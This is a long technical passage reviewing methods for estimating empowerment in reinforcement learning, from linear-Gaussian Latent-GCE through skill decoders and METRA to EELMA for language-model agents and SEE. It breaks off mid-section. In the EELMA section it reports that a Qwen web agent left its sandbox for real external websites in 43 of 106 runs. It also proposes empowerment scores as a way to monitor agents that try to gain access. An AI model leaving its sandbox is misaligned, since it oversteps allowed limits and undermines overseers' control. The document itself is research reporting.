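In another experiment, an agent could reach its goal through a narrow tunnel or take a longer route through a wider one. The reward combined reaching the goal with a weighted empowerment term. The higher the weight, the more the agent preferred the wider tunnel, where it was less likely to hit a wall. The researchers present this as a safety benefit, but the only hazard in this world was a loss of mobility, which empowerment measures directly. A harder test would be a wide tunnel with a fire at the end.

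### When the response is not linear

A string wound on a spool gets shorter whichever way the spool turns. If the agent turns it left and right equally often, the best linear fit between the turn and the length of the string has a slope of zero. Under the linear model, the agent then appears to have no control over the length, although it can set the length as it likes.

A learned action encoder can avoid this by including the squared turn in its code, since the length may be linear in the square. But the encoder in Latent-GCE doesn't receive the starting state, so a single code must make the response linear from every state. This is difficult if an action's effect appears suddenly. For instance, an arm may move a box only at its longest reach, and a linear model either leaves out the box's movement or spreads it over all actions. Salge's group describes the same weakness in the quasi-linear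 method, and points out that empowerment is otherwise good at finding such newly available options.

Chung and colleagues tested a controller that linearises known dynamics around zero action. With a fallen Hopper, the empowerment values fluctuated widely and the Hopper failed to get up. They then linearised around a planned action sequence, choosing the plan with the highest empowerment. The Hopper recovered, but settled in a crouch, which had higher empowerment than standing straight. Latent-GCE differs from both controllers because it fits $G$ to recorded actions and trains a policy on the result, but the experiment still shows how much the choice of reference actions can matter.

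Even the improved version was unreliable on its own. Depending on the optimiser, it kept a single pendulum within 0.1 radians of upright for 23% to 59% of the time after the initial swing-up, and a double pendulum for at most 3%. Adding a reward for being upright raised the best results to 100% for the single pendulum and 86% for the double. Longer horizons didn't always help. Chung's group concludes that scaling empowerment to larger systems needs estimators that do not assume a linear Gaussian channel.

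The published Latent-GCE equation also lacks a drift term, which in the cart formula gave the place where the cart would go without any action. Omitting it can bias the fit. Suppose the true outcome is $10+a$ and the recorded actions have mean 1 and variance 1. The best fit of the form $G\,a$ is then $G=6$, although the true effect of the action is 1. With noise of variance 1 and power 1, this raises the computed capacity from 0.5 to 2.60 bits. If the recorded actions average zero, the fit is correct. The 2019 version collected its data with a random policy, whose actions may average close to zero, but a policy that learns to push in a particular direction from each state does not meet this condition.

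With learned encoders, the action code can contain a component that is the same for every sequence, and this component can supply the drift. Water-filling would then treat the component as something the agent can vary, and so overestimate the agent's control.

### When the noise is not the same everywhere

Minimizing squared prediction error fits $G$ only to the average effect of an action, and Latent-GCE assumes a noise variance of 1 in every state. Suppose an action has the same average effect on firm ground and on ice, with a gain of 1, but the true noise variance is 0.1 on firm ground and 10 on ice. With a power of 1, the true capacities are 1.73 and 0.07 bits. Latent-GCE would assign 0.5 bits to both and so miss the agent's loss of control on ice.

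The linear method itself doesn't require this. Salge and colleagues show how to handle noise that differs between directions or is correlated across them. One rotates and rescales the latent space until the noise has variance 1 in every direction, applies the same transformation to $G$, and continues as before. A version of Latent-GCE that also predicted the noise covariance in each state could use this step, and would distinguish ice from firm ground.

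Whether the noise is Gaussian matters less. For a Gaussian input and a given noise covariance, the channel transmits the least information when the noise is Gaussian. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the capacity if the channel is linear, the noise is independent of the actions, and the covariance used is correct. If the covariance is only assumed, the formula may overestimate the capacity.

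### What the power limit allows

Real motors have a maximum force, but the formula limits only the average square of the action. Salge's group chose this limit because it makes the problem solvable. In the two-step cart example, the optimal first push has an average square of 1.45, which a motor with a maximum push of 1 could not produce. The limit also applies to the whole sequence, so the calculation can use less power at one step to allow more at another, which motors usually cannot do.

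Encoding the actions creates another problem, because the power limit then applies to the code. If the encoder multiplies every action code by 10 and $G$ shrinks by the same factor, the predictions stay the same and the decoder can still rebuild the actions. But the singular values in the worked example fall to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, and with the same power of 2 the capacity drops from 2.22 bits to 0.12. The scale of the latent state has a similar effect, as described earlier.

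The 2019 version penalised codes whose average squared coordinate differed from 1, to make values comparable across training runs and environments. The penalty fixes the overall scale, but the encoder can still stretch some kinds of action sequence and compress others. The loss published in 2020 doesn't include the penalty.

The calculation may allocate power to codes that match no action sequence. If a pendulum agent chooses 16 torques and the encoder turns them into 32 numbers, the codes of real sequences lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions, but water-filling allows Gaussian variation in all 32. A large singular value therefore indicates control only if real action sequences can move the code in the corresponding direction.

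### Whether the data cover the actions

$G$ is reliable only for variations that occur in the data. Suppose that during data collection a robot's two motors always moved by the same amount as each other, $a$, and the outcome was always $2a$. The matrices $(1,\ 1)$, $(2,\ 0)$ and $(5,\ -3)$ all predict this perfectly, but with a power of 1 and noise of variance 1, their capacities are 0.79, 1.16 and 2.56 bits. All three would predict further data of this kind equally well, so neither collecting more of it nor checking the prediction error on it would identify the correct matrix.

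Random actions avoid this problem, but long random sequences rarely keep pushing in one direction. If each of 64 torques is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 8, while the agent could reach 64 by always pushing the same way. The model then has to extrapolate to the sequences with the largest effects. Collecting data with the learned policy, as the 2020 version does, adds purposeful sequences, but as the policy improves, it visits fewer kinds of state and repeats similar actions in them. For example, a pendulum agent that has learned to balance no longer collects data on strong pushes at the bottom.

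To test for this, one can choose action sequences along the directions with the largest singular values, decode them into real actions and carry them out. If these actions shift the latent state, relative to where it would go without them, by as much as $G$ predicts, the agent has the control that the model implies, at least for actions of that size.

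## Estimating control by decoding the action from the features

Latent-GCE predicts how an action will change the features. Other methods use a network to infer which action or skill the agent used from the features before and after. If the inferences are accurate, the features must carry information about the agent's choice. This approach doesn't require a linear model or an assumption about latent noise, and most information-based methods for learning skills rely on it.

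### A lower bound from a skill decoder

Suppose an agent in state $s$ draws a skill $Z$ and ends up with features $F$. The features then carry this much information about the skill:

$$I(Z;F\mid s)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid F,s)$$

The designer decides how often the agent uses each skill, so $H(Z)$ is known. The other term depends on $p(z\mid s,f)$, the true probability that the agent used skill $z$ if features $f$ followed state $s$, and nobody knows this probability. A skill decoder $q(z\mid s,f)$ is a network that estimates it. Replacing $\log p$ with $\log q+\log(p/q)$ gives

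$$I(Z;F\mid s)=\underbrace{H(Z)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(Z\mid s,F)\big]}_{\text{estimate}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_F\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid s,F)\,\big\|\,q(z\mid s,F)\big)\Big]}_{\text{decoder's error}}$$

A divergence is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. It is exact when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. Training is ordinary classification: one shows the decoder the features and raises the probability it gives to the skill the agent used. (The guarantee is for fresh experience. A decoder that has memorised its training examples can score above the true information on them.)

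Suppose four skills are equally likely, so that $H(Z)$ is 2 bits, and a decoder always gives the right skill a probability of 0.7. The average log-probability is $\log_2 0.7=-0.51$, so the estimate is 1.49 bits. The true value is 2 bits, because the skill the decoder rates most probable is always the right one, which means the features identify the skill completely. The estimate is 0.51 bits too low only because the decoder gives the right skill a probability of 0.7 instead of 1.

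The table compares this with truly ambiguous features, which indicate the right skill 70% of the time and each of the other skills 10% of the time.

| Decoder's favourite is right | Probability it gives its favourite | Estimate | True information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.7 | 1.49 bits | 2 bits |
| 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 70% of the time | 0.99 | −0.48 bits | 0.64 bits |

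An overconfident decoder can push the estimate below zero, even though the true information is never negative. A negative estimate is still a valid lower bound, but it indicates only that the decoder is poor.

With features in place of states, the encoder's loss adds to the decoder's error:

$$I(Z;S'\mid s)-\text{estimate}=I(Z;S'\mid F,s)+\text{decoder's error}$$

A low estimate may mean that the agent controls little, that the encoder discarded the evidence of its actions, or that the decoder failed to detect it. The decoder also replaces the assumed noise in determining how finely the measure distinguishes outcomes. An ideal decoder would use even the faintest trace of a footprint in the features, but a real network will probably miss it. This sensitivity depends on the decoder's architecture and training, which are harder to report than a noise variance.

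*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains why guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the outcome. From the middle of a grid, the agent may reach any of four neighbouring cells. A network that predicts a single Gaussian will centre it between them, where the agent never goes. Guessing the action avoids this problem because only one action leads from one given cell to another.

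The same article describes a case in which decoding actions overestimates control. At each step a dealer lays a random card on the table, and a robot waves left if the card is red and right if it is black. The cards stay on the table, so a decoder can infer every wave from the final scene. The estimated control is then one bit per card, although the robot has changed nothing. This error disappears if the decoder instead predicts a skill that the robot drew before the first card, because the cards hold no information about that draw.

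### From action sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the bound to empowerment. Their decoder predicts the agent's actions one at a time from the states before and after the sequence, using its earlier predictions for each new one. For image inputs, a convolutional network supplies the state features. The world's transition probabilities enter the bound only through an average, so the bound can be estimated from recorded experience without a model of the world. The method also adjusts the probability of each action sequence to approach the channel capacity. But the sequences are open-loop, meaning that they are chosen in advance and don't respond to the states reached along the way.

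Maximilian Karl and colleagues followed in 2017 with a method they called variational empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, Mohamed and Rezende's method and Latent-GCE as the first to maximise empowerment with deep learning, though only in simple settings.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced action sequences with closed-loop skills, which they call options. A round of training runs as follows:

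1. Draw a skill $z$ with probability $p(z)$ and follow its policy until it stops.
2. Let the decoder guess the skill from the first and last states.
3. Reward the policy with $\log q(z\mid s,s')-\log p(z)$. This is high when other skills rarely end in the same place.
4. Adjust the decoder towards the skill the agent actually used.

The average reward equals the lower bound, so it can be used both to train the agent and to estimate its effective empowerment. In one test, an agent learned 30 equally likely skills on a grid where it moved in a random direction on 20% of its steps. It learned to go to a different small area for each skill. Perfect recognition of the skills would have given an estimate of $\log_2 30=4.91$ bits.

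Another test shows that open-loop empowerment can underestimate an agent's control. A corridor leads to a square laid out like a chessboard, where only left and right are safe on one colour and only up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent with a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on. Exact open-loop empowerment is low inside the square and falls as the plan gets longer. With closed-loop skills, the agent learned to travel to different parts of the square.

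Gregor's group could also train $p(z)$, so that skills with the same result, like the idle moves in the corner of the grid, don't get too much weight. But the reward is noisy until both $p(z)$ and the decoder have converged, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) attributes unstable training to this noise. It reports that later methods did relatively well on hard continuous control tasks by keeping $p(z)$ uniform, which leaves only the policies to make the skills differ. Gregor and colleagues also proposed a version that doesn't fix the number of skills in advance, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that its reward is biased in worlds with chance events.

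*Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN; Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) trains the decoder to predict the skill from any state along the way instead of only the last one. The quantity being estimated depends on which states the decoder is given. Suppose an agent in a hallway has two skills, "go to the kitchen and stay" and "go to the bedroom and stay". From the hallway, it has 1 bit of control over where it ends up. Once it is in the kitchen, its next state $S'$ gives no information about the skill $Z$ beyond what the current state $S$ already gives, so $I(Z;S'\mid S)$ there is zero. Ji and colleagues list methods that maximise $I(Z;S)$, $I(Z;S,S')$, $I(Z;S'\mid S)$ and the information about the final state. The values of these quantities are not comparable, even for the same agent.

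### Why a decoder underrates new behaviour

These methods alternate between fitting the decoder to the current policy and using that decoder to improve the policy. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) argue in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* that this alternation is a main reason for the methods' uneven results.

Suppose that two of an agent's four skills go left and the other two go right. The decoder learns to give each of the two possible skills a probability of 1/2, and the estimate is correct at 1 bit. A better policy, in which the four skills go left, up, right and down, has 2 bits of control. But the old decoder still gives the correct skill a probability of 1/2 on the left and right. Suppose it gives all four skills equal probability in the two places it has never seen. The average log-probability is then $-1.5$, and the estimate for the better policy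 is 0.5 bits, so an agent that maximizes this estimate would keep its old skills.

To fix this, Levy and colleagues also give the decoder the parameters $\theta$ of the skill policy, so that it can estimate the diversity of a policy the agent hasn't yet adopted. The learner now proposes a complete vector $\theta$ and receives the bound for that policy as its reward, in place of rewards for individual actions.

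A policy network has thousands of parameters, too many for one decoder to handle, so the researchers train a separate decoder for each parameter on small changes to it while the others keep their current values. Each parameter also has its own critic, which then learns how the bound responds. Together, the critics give the direction in which to change the whole policy.

They tested the method in six small worlds with skills of seven actions each. Two worlds gave the agent coordinates and four gave it images of 32 by 32 pixels, from which it also had to learn an encoder. The table gives four of the results, converted from nats to bits.

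| World | Decoder that sees $\theta$ | Same method, decoder without $\theta$ | Variational Intrinsic Control | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, coordinates | 11.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | −0.6 |
| Room, images | 8.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Room, images with random background | 6.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Pushing an object, images | 9.2 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

In the room with coordinates, the full method's result corresponds to about 2,980 perfectly distinguishable skills, against about 60 for Variational Intrinsic Control. The comparison with the decoder that doesn't see $\theta$ is the most informative, because the rest of the method is the same. But every entry is a lower bound, and a low one may reflect a poorly fitting decoder, a lack of skills, or both. DIAYN's negative values, for example, can't measure how varied its skills are. One could separate the two causes by fitting a fresh decoder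 to each finished set of skills.

The method also needs a model of how the world responds to actions, and the researchers describe it as compute-intensive. They chose worlds with few underlying variables partly to limit the computation and partly to check by eye whether the skills covered every reachable state.

### Decoding by comparison

When skills are continuous vectors, a decoder can't list a probability for each. A contrastive decoder instead computes a score $f(s,s',z)$ for how well a skill fits a transition, and compares the score of the actual skill with those of other skills $z'$ that the agent could have drawn:

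$$q(z\mid s,s')=\frac{p(z)\,e^{f(s,s',z)}}{\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{f(s,s',z')}\big]}$$

Putting this into the bound cancels $p(z)$ and leaves, in nats,

$$I(Z;S,S')\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[f(s,s',z)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{f(s,s',z')}\big]\Big]$$

Thomas and colleagues' version of selectivity has the same form. In practice, one estimates the inner average from a limited number of alternatives, which also caps the result.

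Many recent methods use one particular score. Each skill is a unit vector in latent space, and the score is the movement of the features in the skill's direction:

$$f(s,s',z)=\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the four skills point in the four compass directions, and each skill moves the features a distance $r$ in its own direction. The correct skill scores $r$, the opposite skill scores $-r$, and the other two score 0.

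| Distance $r$ | Probability for the right skill | Information | Movement along the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.10 bits | 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.86 bits | 3 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 2.00 bits | 10 |

Going from 3 to 10 adds only 0.14 bits, since the decoder could already recognise the skills. An agent rewarded for information therefore has little reason to go that far, while one rewarded for movement gains as much from the tenth step as from the first.

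### Information or distance

Seohong Park and colleagues built METRA (metric-aware abstraction, 2024) on this difference. They argue that mutual information only rewards skills that an observer can tell apart, so it may leave most of the world unvisited. A robot that leans in eight slightly different directions has 3 bits of mutual information if its sensors are precise enough, the same as one that walks to eight distant places. METRA therefore maximises a Wasserstein dependency measure, which depends on how far apart the outcomes of different skills are. Its encoder is supposed to move the features by at most one unit per time step, so that two states can be far apart in latent space only if getting from one to the other takes many steps. The policy's reward at each step is the movement $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z$. Without discounting, these rewards add up to how far the features have moved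 in the skill's direction.

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) reply that METRA's success doesn't require abandoning mutual information. METRA's training uses one penalty for all transitions, so it limits the average squared step rather than each step. In a simulated four-legged "ant", the average settled at 0.99 while individual steps varied around it.

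They then show that this penalty approximates the comparison term in the contrastive bound. Write $\delta=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, and let the alternative skills be spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions. For small steps,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\delta\cdot z'}\big]\approx\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2d}$$

For a step of length 1 in two dimensions, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation is 0.25. METRA's encoder therefore learns from nearly the same objective as a contrastive decoder. When Zheng's group replaced METRA's encoder loss with the contrastive one, the ant covered as much ground as before.

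The policy's reward fits a pure information account less well. METRA omits the comparison term from this reward, which is why the reward keeps growing in the table above. Zheng and colleagues interpret the remaining term as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, which adds information about the skill and subtracts information that the feature change keeps about the transition. Their method, contrastive successor features, also omits the comparison term from the policy's reward. It trains the encoder with the contrastive bound and rewards the policy for movement along $z$. (Successor features predict the sum of future feature changes, and multiplying them by $z$ gives the value of an action.) The method performed roughly as well as METRA on six simulated control tasks.

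When the researchers put the comparison term back into the policy's reward, their method failed to discover skills. They concluded that maximising mutual information alone may not be enough, which concedes much of METRA's practical point. Performance also collapsed when they used a general-purpose network or a distance-based kernel as the score instead of the product with $z$. This supports the same conclusion, because a more flexible score should have done at least as well if only the amount of information mattered.

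Levy and colleagues offer another explanation for such failures, which is that the objective is sound but the bound is loose for any policy that differs from the current one. Their method learned thousands of skills in a continuous room, which is evidence against the view that maximising information cannot produce large sets of skills in continuous worlds. Contrastive successor features stayed between −0.9 and 0.4 bits in their six worlds, although the comparison puts that method at a disadvantage because its policy doesn't maximise information. The failure in Zheng's ablation is consistent with either explanation, since the decoder didn't see the policy's parameters, and an agent rewarded in bits would also have had little reason to travel far. Running Levy's decoder on the ant would help to decide between the explanations, but the amount of computation it needs is an obstacle.

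The choice matters more for measuring control than for training. Movement in latent space is measured in units that depend on the encoder, not in bits. A METRA agent with a high return has moved its features a long way, but the return doesn't measure how reliably one could tell its skills apart. Ji, Lin and colleagues start from contrastive successor features and put the comparison term back, so that the skills' average return is again a lower bound on effective empowerment. They also look further ahead by comparing states a random number of steps apart. In continuous tasks, a decoder given the skill's starting state overfitted to it, so they used the current state instead.

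### Estimating control for language-model agents

A language-model agent observes text, such as a web page, and acts by writing text, such as a command to click a link. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses contrastive scores to estimate how much such agents control. The method, EELMA, takes the agent's next action as the input and an observation a random number of steps later as the output. It measures effective empowerment, because the agent acts as it normally would.

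Text is an awkward output, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings for the same state. EELMA therefore embeds it first:

1. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into a vector. Most of its weights stay fixed, and a small set of added weights adapts it to the task.
2. A small network compresses the vector to 32 numbers.
3. One network $\phi$ encodes the present, either the observation $o$ alone or the observation together with the action $a$. Another, $\psi$, encodes the later observation $o_+$.
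4. Training raises the products $\phi(o)\cdot\psi(o_+)$ and $\phi(o,a)\cdot\psi(o_+)$ for observations that really followed, and lowers them for observations from other runs.

Both products are necessary because the comparison draws on observations from all over the world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that such a comparison measures $I(S,A;S')$, which is $I(S;S')+I(A;S'\mid S)$. An agent that sits locked in one of two rooms, each half of the time, would score 1 bit even if its actions did nothing, since the present room predicts the later one. EELMA subtracts this part:

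$$\phi(o,a)\cdot\psi(o_+)-\phi(o)\cdot\psi(o_+)\ \approx\ \log\frac{p(o_+\mid o,a)}{p(o_+\mid o)}$$

The average of this difference estimates $I(A;O_+\mid O)$, but it is not a lower bound, because the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues say that the approximation holds only if the remaining errors cancel on average, which finite training doesn't guarantee.

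The researchers tested EELMA in two text games small enough to calculate empowerment by counting outcomes. GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid with four boxes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Tower of Hanoi with four disks. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the values from counting. When the observations were paraphrased, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in Tower of Hanoi, and performance also fell.

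The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites on which agents carry out tasks. Song and colleagues compared estimated empowerment with discounted reward, which counts a success for less the longer it takes. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, though each of these figures is based on only four models. There was no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of the simple measures of variety. With only 16 points, the 0.39 correlation is not statistically significant.

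The choice of discounted reward also matters. On the site modelled on Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but o3's estimated empowerment was lower, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71. o3 also had a lower discounted reward because it needed more steps, so estimated empowerment ranks the two models in the same order as discounted reward but in the opposite order to task completion.

Song and colleagues examined the cases that didn't fit. Qwen had high empowerment on the Reddit site despite poor results, and in 43 of 106 runs it had left the sandbox for real external websites. In τ-bench, a customer-service test with software tools, empowerment on airline tasks rose with model size as expected, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits across three sizes of Qwen2.5. On retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed, it fell with size. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls,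 each of which produced a different error message. These calls did determine what the agent read next, so they carried real information, though it was useless for the task.

In another test, agents had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page. Valid passwords scored an average of 0.15 bits and invalid ones −0.11, and the researchers suggest using such scores to monitor agents for attempts to gain access. The exact version of this score is the quantity $d_a$ from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which measures how distinctive an action's results are, not how many options it opens up. If an agent typed right and wrong passwords equally often on the same page, and the two never led to the same later pages, both would score 1 bit. The empowerment of the page the agent reaches after logging in would better measure the access it has gained.

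EELMA also learns from actions the agents chose themselves, so it can count correlation as control. If an agent's goal isn't part of the observation, its first click can reveal that goal and so help predict pages it will reach many steps later, even if the click changed nothing. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones and measuring how well those predict what follows would remove this error.

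## Estimating the most control a state allows

A skill decoder tests one set of skills, so its score cannot show what a better set would achieve from the same state. The hiker who uses only two of the eight trails from the peak, equally often, has 1 bit of effective empowerment there out of a potential 3, and a decoder that gives the right trail a probability of 0.8 scores it at $1+\log_2 0.8=0.68$ bits. In general,

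$$\text{decoder's score}\ \le\ \text{effective empowerment}\ \le\ \text{potential empowerment}$$

The first gap closes as the decoder improves, but the second closes only when the agent learns better skills. Until then, comparisons between states can be wrong. If the same hiker knows all four paths from a fork in the valley, the estimate for the fork with a good decoder is 2 bits, which ranks it above the peak.

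An upper bound would show how large the remaining gap is. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that potential empowerment is a kind of radius:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\min_{q}\ \max_{p}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ ranges over the distributions of future states that the agent's behaviour can produce from $s$, and $q$ over all distributions of states. For any guess at $q$, the divergence from the most distant $p$ is therefore an upper bound. In the corner of the grid, the first round of Blahut-Arimoto puts the capacity between 1.37 bits, the average of the $d_a$, and 2.32 bits, the largest of them. After the next round, both bounds are 1.58 bits. With images or continuous states, finding the most distant $p$ means searching all possible behaviours, and a search that misses it no longer gives an upper bound. The methods that scale therefore approach potential empowerment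 from below.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* also shows that skills can be equally likely without loss of generality if they are continuous vectors, because a policy can assign more vectors to an outcome it should produce more often. Only the policies then need to be improved, from every state an agent might want to compare. Two methods published in October 2026 attempt this, one by practising skills in many places and the other by learning from recordings alone.

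### One policy to find states, another to test them

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that one can train a policy both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high. SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), the method in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, uses a separate policy for each purpose. A skill policy tries to produce outcomes from which a decoder can identify the skill, and a seeking policy looks for states where it can do so well. Training repeats these steps:

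1. Run the seeking policy for 100 steps and record the state $s_0$ it reaches.
2. Draw a random skill $z$ and follow it from $s_0$ for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in the game described below.
3. Train a contrastive decoder to recognise the skill from two states a random number of steps apart.
4. Improve the skill policy, with the decoder's score as its reward.
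5. Predict the score of eight random skills started from each visited state, and reward the seeking policy with their average.

The prediction in the last step comes from a value network $Q$, which learns the discounted average of the scores that follow an action:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}(s)=\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}Q(s,a_k;\,s,z_k)$$

The state $s$ appears twice because it is both where the agent is and where the skill begins. On average, this estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, provided the value network is accurate. If the network overestimates the value of a state where the agent has never practised, the seeking policy will steer the agent there. The switch in each episode helps to correct such errors, because the agent then tries its skills from that state.

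Ji and colleagues adapt a guarantee from Variational Intrinsic Control. If the decoder always fits the current skills exactly and each policy update improves the skills as measured by that decoder, effective empowerment from a given state never falls between rounds. But it may never reach the maximum. In the earlier example, where two of four skills go left and two go right, the guarantee allows an agent to stay at 1 bit forever. The conditions also don't hold for real networks.

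The comparison term turns the decoder's raw score into a bound on information, but it also discourages exploration. As another compromise, SEE leaves the term out of the skill reward for the first 30% of training, phases it in until 80%, and keeps it in full after that. The estimates are therefore meant as lower bounds only near the end of a run.

### Choosing what the agent should control

In SEE, Ji and colleagues give the decoder only the features they want the agent to control, while both policies receive the full observation. In effect, they choose the first stage of the encoder by hand, and the decoder learns its own features from the ones they selected.

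| Task | What the decoder sees | Where the seeking policy goes | What the skills then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 numbers describing a four-legged robot and a ball | The middle of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's two coordinates | The ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Nine coordinates of three cubes | Behind the cubes, where it stays | Knock the cubes in different directions |
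| Craftax-Classic | 12 features of the player's inventory | States with more materials and tools | Mine, build and craft |

Ant and AntSoccer use the same robot and arena. The full state includes the ball, so moving the ball would also have helped the decoder in Ant. But the robot can already produce recognisable outcomes by walking, so it doesn't need the ball. The size of the latent space may contribute to this, because skills in both tasks are directions in a two-dimensional space, which the robot's own position can fill.

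Restricting the features can only lower the true capacity, but here it leads to behaviour that most designers would find more interesting. By restricting them, the designer has told the agent what matters. AntSoccer also makes the task easier by starting the robot most of the way to the ball, whereas in Ant it starts in a corner.

In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, the restriction also prevents unwanted skills. An agent with full control over its health could lower it as well as raise it, so the researchers excluded health, hunger and thirst. The agent still learned to avoid and fight enemies, because a dead player cannot change its inventory.

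### What SEE achieved

Crafter resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player has 17 actions and sees part of the world, encoded as 1,345 numbers. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. SEE's agents never received rewards for these achievements, and after a billion steps they unlocked 7 to 8 per episode. According to *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023), a standard reinforcement learning agent can solve all but four of the 22.

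The best earlier result without external rewards came from C-TeC, which rewards an agent for reaching states from which its learned features predict the future poorly. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) also trained it for a billion steps in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. Mohamed and colleagues plot the sum of the success rates for all achievements, which equals the average number of achievements per episode, and Ji and colleagues put this number at about 5.5.

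The comparison favours SEE in at least two ways. For every step of play, SEE used another 0.9 simulator steps to try out skills from copied states, so a billion steps of play took about 1.9 billion in total. The inventory features also gave it a strong hint. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for collecting a material or making a tool, and the twelve items the decoder sees are probably those materials and tools. C-TeC seems to have had no such help in this game. Running C-TeC on the inventory alone would show how much of the difference comes from seeking empowerment.

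The agents' behaviour in individual episodes fits the idea of gaining control and then using it. In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Different skills from that state led the agent to sleep, build a furnace, plant a sapling or defeat an enemy. Early in training, agents surrounded themselves with plants and tables at night, which the researchers describe as building a house. These house examples are selected episodes, so they don't show how often agents build them. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

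In the robot tasks, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Latent-GCE and with Mohamed and Rezende's decoder of action sequences, and gave both methods the same features as SEE. In Ant, policies trained with either method barely moved. In AntSoccer, neither reached the ball reliably, and Latent-GCE sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the robot has less control over it. In BuilderBench, both methods disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them.

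Neither baseline had complete public code, so the researchers wrote their own versions. These reproduced the published difference on a pendulum, where Latent-GCE identified the upright position and the other method did not, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failures. But both baselines measure open-loop empowerment, over 100 actions for Latent-GCE and 30 for the other, while a walking robot has to react to its own movements. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from closed-loop skills and how much from a better estimator.

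### What happens when parts of SEE are removed

Without the switch, the agent practised its skills only from the usual starting state. It still learned useful skills there, but the seeking policy ended up far from the middle of the arena in Ant and far from the cubes in BuilderBench. A value network trained only on skills that begin in one state has little basis for comparing other states.

The decoder's form also mattered. SEE scores a skill by how far the features move in the skill's direction. When the researchers instead used a network that could combine the two states in any way, the ball in AntSoccer visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 under the standard method. In Ant, this more flexible decoder produced a higher empowerment estimate but worse behaviour, because it had learned to recognise skills from tiny differences that hardly affect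 where the robot goes. To limit this, SEE trains the decoder in the robot tasks on states with added Gaussian noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 in Ant and AntSoccer and 0.01 in BuilderBench.

A decoder needs skills that are independent of their starting state, or it may recognise a skill by where it starts rather than by its effect. In Craftax-Classic, SEE ensures this by copying a state and starting new random skills from it. In the robot tasks, it normally takes two states from anywhere along a skill's path, which gives more varied examples but breaks the independence. Using the stricter scheme instead caused little trouble in BuilderBench and AntSoccer, but in Ant the decoder overfitted and the seeking policy hardly moved.

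The game results show most clearly that training choices that improve play can make the empowerment estimate less reliable. Leaving out the comparison term throughout training raised the count to more than nine achievements, but the estimate was then no longer a lower bound on empowerment. Including the term throughout gave far fewer achievements and a lower estimate. With the looser decoder from the robot tasks, agents still unlocked many achievements while the estimate collapsed, so a high achievement count is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

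### Learning from recordings where skills would lead

SEE learns about a state by sending the agent there. Garg and colleagues instead estimate potential empowerment from a fixed set of recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$. These transitions weren't collected by following a known set of skills, so they have no skill labels for training a decoder. The method has to predict where a skill would lead.

For each of $K=50$ skills, the method learns an occupancy, $p^z(s_+\mid s,a)$. This is the probability that an agent which takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$ will be in state $s_+$ a random number of steps later. Occupancies obey a recursion:

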